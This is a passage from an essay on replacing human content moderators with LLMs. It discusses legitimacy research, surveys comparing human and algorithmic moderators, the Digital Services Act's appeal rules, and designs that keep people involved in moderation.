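Huang argues that research on LLM moderation has focused too much on accuracy and should ask whether the process is legitimate, meaning both justified and accepted. In easy cases, a moderator should be accurate, fast and transparent. Cases can be hard because the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or a rule's wording defeats its purpose. People can reasonably disagree about the answer in these cases, so Huang would judge the moderator by the quality of its reasons and by whether users had a say.

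This distinction makes the imaginary software harder to define. By Huang's count, 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024 had dissenting opinions. If the best reviewers disagree about hard posts as often as the justices did about these cases, software can agree with some of them but not all. Huang also points out that a 99.99% accurate system would still be worrying if most of its errors affected one minority.

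Surveys offer little evidence that people simply prefer human moderators. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) showed 93 US Facebook users four decisions each, on posts chosen mainly because people disagreed about them. It attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, and chose at random whether the post had stayed up. No process was therefore more accurate than another, so the study is a fairly direct test of what people value apart from accuracy.

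Participants answered five questions about each decision, giving it a legitimacy score from 5 to 25. The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 higher than the jury. The algorithm scored 0.78 points lower than the contractor, but this difference could be due to chance. Stanford HAI's policymaker summary, *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), says participants also considered experts more legitimate than contractors, but the 1.02-point difference was not statistically significant.

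The participants also compared the four processes directly.

| Process | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but more people trusted the experts. Contractors, whose work LLMs are now taking over, did badly on both impartiality and trust. Participants also cared a great deal about getting the result they wanted. Each one-point rise in how well the outcome matched a participant's own view added 1.87 points to the legitimacy score, slightly more than the gap between the algorithm and the experts.

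A larger experiment found even less difference in how people rated human and software moderators. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either hate speech or swearing, then told them a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a named employee, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. On seven-point scales, participants rated the two about equally for fairness, legitimacy and trust.

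People rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human moderator, by 4.90 to 4.66, when neither gave a specific reason or linked to the rules. Giving a specific reason raised both scores and put the human slightly ahead, at 5.33 to 5.26. Linking to the community guidelines, as platforms often do, made the outcome seem less fair than giving no explanation, mostly when the moderator was the algorithm.

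Both experiments took place before platforms used LLMs widely, and both surveyed bystanders. Someone who has just lost a business account may care much more than a bystander about reaching a human. The larger experiment also included only correct removals, and earlier research suggests that people judge mistakes more harshly when software makes them than when a person does.

The transparency result also shows why acceptance isn't enough. People given equally little information considered the algorithm more open than the employee. A company could use such impressions to make a process more popular without improving it.

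Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, gives a better reason for human hearings. He cites research by Tom Tyler and others suggesting that people in court accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if they had a voice and the court treated them with respect. Wu considers Eugene Volokh's reply that the preference for human judges may fade if software produces good decisions and good opinions. The surveys mildly support Volokh, but they didn't let participants argue with a moderator. A voice is worth having only if it can change the outcome. An LLM that reconsidered its verdict in light of new evidence could offer users that chance, which a tired contractor with a quota might not.

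### Where new rules come from

Enforcing a bad rule accurately doesn't fix it. Huang describes a case in which Facebook removed a comment calling another user a "cowardly bot" because its rules prohibited such negative claims about a person's character. The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the rules but overturned it because it conflicted with the company's stated values and with human rights law. Software that applied the rule perfectly would also have removed the comment.

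The opposite problem is a gap in the rules. In 2018, Twitter proposed to ban dehumanising language about groups of people, after concluding that many people found some tweets abusive that broke no existing rule. Wu compares the announcement to a government agency issuing a new regulation. Before Twitter could write the new rule, somebody had to notice that the existing ones allowed tweets they should have prohibited.

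According to the argument from rule-making, people notice such things by deciding cases, while models learn from past decisions and repeat them. Neumann and colleagues apply this argument to communities that use policy prompts. When volunteers stop applying their own rules, they lose expertise and the community gets less of the feedback it needs to revise those rules. The founder of the bereavement group might notice a change in what members are willing to joke about if she reads the posts herself, but if software handles everything, she may find out only when somebody complains.

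Neumann and colleagues also worry that a community will rewrite its rules to suit the software. "Be gentle with the newly bereaved" might become "no jokes in replies to anyone who joined within the past year", which is easier to apply but protects the wrong people. The community doesn't fully control the prompt, either. The model's developer gives it instructions that take priority over the community's, so a general instruction to be cautious with jokes about death could override a rule that widowed members wrote to allow them.

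The paper is a short argument and includes no study of a community that has tried this. Its claim that AI can only look backward is too strong for LLMs, which can apply a rule as soon as someone writes it. A model could even group recent complaints and suggest a new rule, though the community would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

People could keep writing policy while machines apply it, but they would need to learn how their rules work in practice. Legislators don't try cases, but they hear about the results from judges, lawyers and constituents. Platform staff would have appeals, user reports and statistics, each of which leaves something out. Authors appeal against removals, but the schoolteacher may not know that post B exists, and so wouldn't report it. Statistics count only violations of existing rules, and Meta now uses AI to help measure those too.

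Random samples help, but they can be slow to reveal rare problems. Suppose software decides a million posts a week, and 50 of them involve a new kind of cruelty that no rule covers. A weekly sample of 2,000 posts would include one such post about every ten weeks. Having people read everything wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If 500 reviewers shared the million posts equally at random, only about 48 of them would see any of the new cases, and hardly any would see two. Those who did see one might dismiss it as an oddity unless reviewers had time to compare notes.

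The policy team therefore needs enough experience to recognise what is wrong with unusual posts, and help finding them, which software may be good at. The company also needs some reviewers to keep deciding cases. The software matched the best reviewers on this year's posts, but without new human decisions to compare it with, the company can't check whether it matches them on next year's.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

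EU law already requires platforms to keep some people involved in moderation. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain about a decision, electronically and for free. They can challenge removals, demotions, account closures and limits on earning money from their posts. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt.

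The Act allows software alone to make the first decision, if the platform discloses this. The platform must then give a reasoned decision on each complaint. Suitably qualified employees must supervise these decisions, and software may not make them alone. In the EU, this rules out the strongest form of the claim that LLMs can replace reviewers, in which AI would decide appeals too.

The wording doesn't make clear how much the staff must do. One employee might read the post and the complaint, check the background and write a decision. Another might supervise software that recommends 500 decisions a day and approve nearly all of them. The Act doesn't specify how long a review should take, and it doesn't require the employee to reach a view before seeing the software's recommendation.

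Serious review would be expensive but possible. Users have contested 165 million decisions under the Act. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 2.75 million hours, or roughly 1,600 years of full-time work, spread across all the platforms. At ten minutes each, it would take about 16,000 years. Companies will be tempted to let software do most of the reviewing.

A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified out-of-court body, which must be independent of the platforms and normally has 90 days to decide. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The body's decision isn't binding, and users can also go to court.

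A right to appeal is of little use if users can't explain why they think a decision was wrong. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process did not let users submit explanations or evidence, according to the American Society of International Law. A human reviewer in that process would have had to decide without hearing the user's side.

On 30 November 2026, the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to simplify complaints and to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), objects that wrongful account closures remain an unsolved problem. Easier forms should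 bring more cases to Meta, but they don't ensure that anyone will consider each one carefully.

### Ways to keep people in part of the process

Appeals are one of several ways to combine people with software, and each design keeps a different part of what reviewers contributed.

| Design | What it preserves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People decide appeals | A say for the user, and someone who can reverse the decision | Harm to people who never appeal |
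| People check a random sample | An estimate of error rates that doesn't depend on complaints, and practice in judging ordinary posts | Rare kinds of post |
| Software passes uncertain cases to people | Human attention to many disputed cases | Cases where the software is confident but wrong |
| Community moderators decide, with software to help | Local knowledge and control over local rules | Unfair moderators, and norms that hurt outsiders |

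Huang proposes a workflow that combines older classifiers, an LLM, human moderators and experts. The classifiers handle categories with fairly clear rules, such as copyright infringement. The LLM screens more difficult categories, such as hate speech, and passes hard cases to the moderators, who also hear appeals. It also gives the moderators background information and helps them draft explanations. Experts decide the most important cases and those in which the user is still dissatisfied.

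Having a moderator pick the verdict and an LLM write the reasons is a sensible division of work, but the user may receive a fluent argument that nobody at the company had in mind. The moderator could avoid this by writing a one-line reason first and having the LLM expand it.

The workflow also depends on recognising hard cases. A platform can ask the model how confident it is, run it several times to see whether its answers vary, or look for posts on which the model and a person disagree. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) suggests another signal. In its experiment, 1,854 US adults and six reasoning models compared pairs of posts and chose which was more likely to break a policy like X's. Difficulty had similar effects on how long people took and how much text the models generated. An unusually long chain of reasoning might therefore mean that a person should look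 at the post.

None of these signals is reliable enough to use alone. Huang cites research showing that LLMs tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty doesn't always match disagreement among people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hard cases, and the software sends human reviewers the 200 posts with the lowest confidence scores. If these include 60 of the hard cases, the software decides the other 40 alone. A random check of 200 of the remaining 9,800 posts would probably find at most one of the 40. Appeals might reveal several more, but only if the people affected know about the decision and think it is worth contesting.

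Using both random checks and appeals helps because they miss different cases. Random checks can show whether the software is overconfident, and appeals can reveal types of error too rare to turn up in a sample. In the random checks, the reviewer should decide before she sees the software's verdict, or she may simply agree with it.

Community moderators preserve the most knowledge of local norms, and they can change a rule as soon as they see it has failed. They also work for free, so a platform may want to give them work it used to pay for. In a group of 200 people, an LLM could remove spam and draft replies while the founder decides about the jokes. That would save her time without taking away the cases she learns from.

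### How Wu's prediction has fared

Wu predicted in 2019 that people and software would together govern online speech, with software handling routine matters and people deciding the hard cases. He advised designers to model their systems on the autopilot, which leaves difficult situations to a pilot, rather than on the self-driving car. By then, Facebook had told Congress that it expected to automate hate speech control within five to ten years.

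Wu's prediction describes current moderation well. Neumann and colleagues report that human moderators now mostly review edge cases and appeals, and label training data. The Oversight Board, which was only a plan when Wu wrote, now decides some of Meta's hardest cases. Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged platforms to make their increased use of automation temporary, but it now describes automation as "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online".

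Wu underestimated how far software would improve. He thought it could do little more than follow rules and copy existing patterns. One of his hard cases was recognizing that "I'm going to kill my husband" may be a figure of speech, which current LLMs can often do. He remains more convincing about his other kinds of hard case, those in which values conflict and those in which so much is at stake that a person should decide.

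He also hoped that automating routine work would give people more time for difficult decisions. Meta seems to have used some of the time saved to cut staff instead. Wu had warned that cost-cutting could produce a bad hybrid in which a "token human presence" placates people while software makes the real decisions.

Wu considered the border between human and machine decisions the most important part of the design, and asked who should decide when a case reaches a person. Meta made that choice itself when it decided not to prioritise reports of the monkey emojis for human review. Under the Digital Services Act, a user in the EU can complain about such a decision and the company must involve qualified staff, so the platform no longer decides alone when a person reviews a case.
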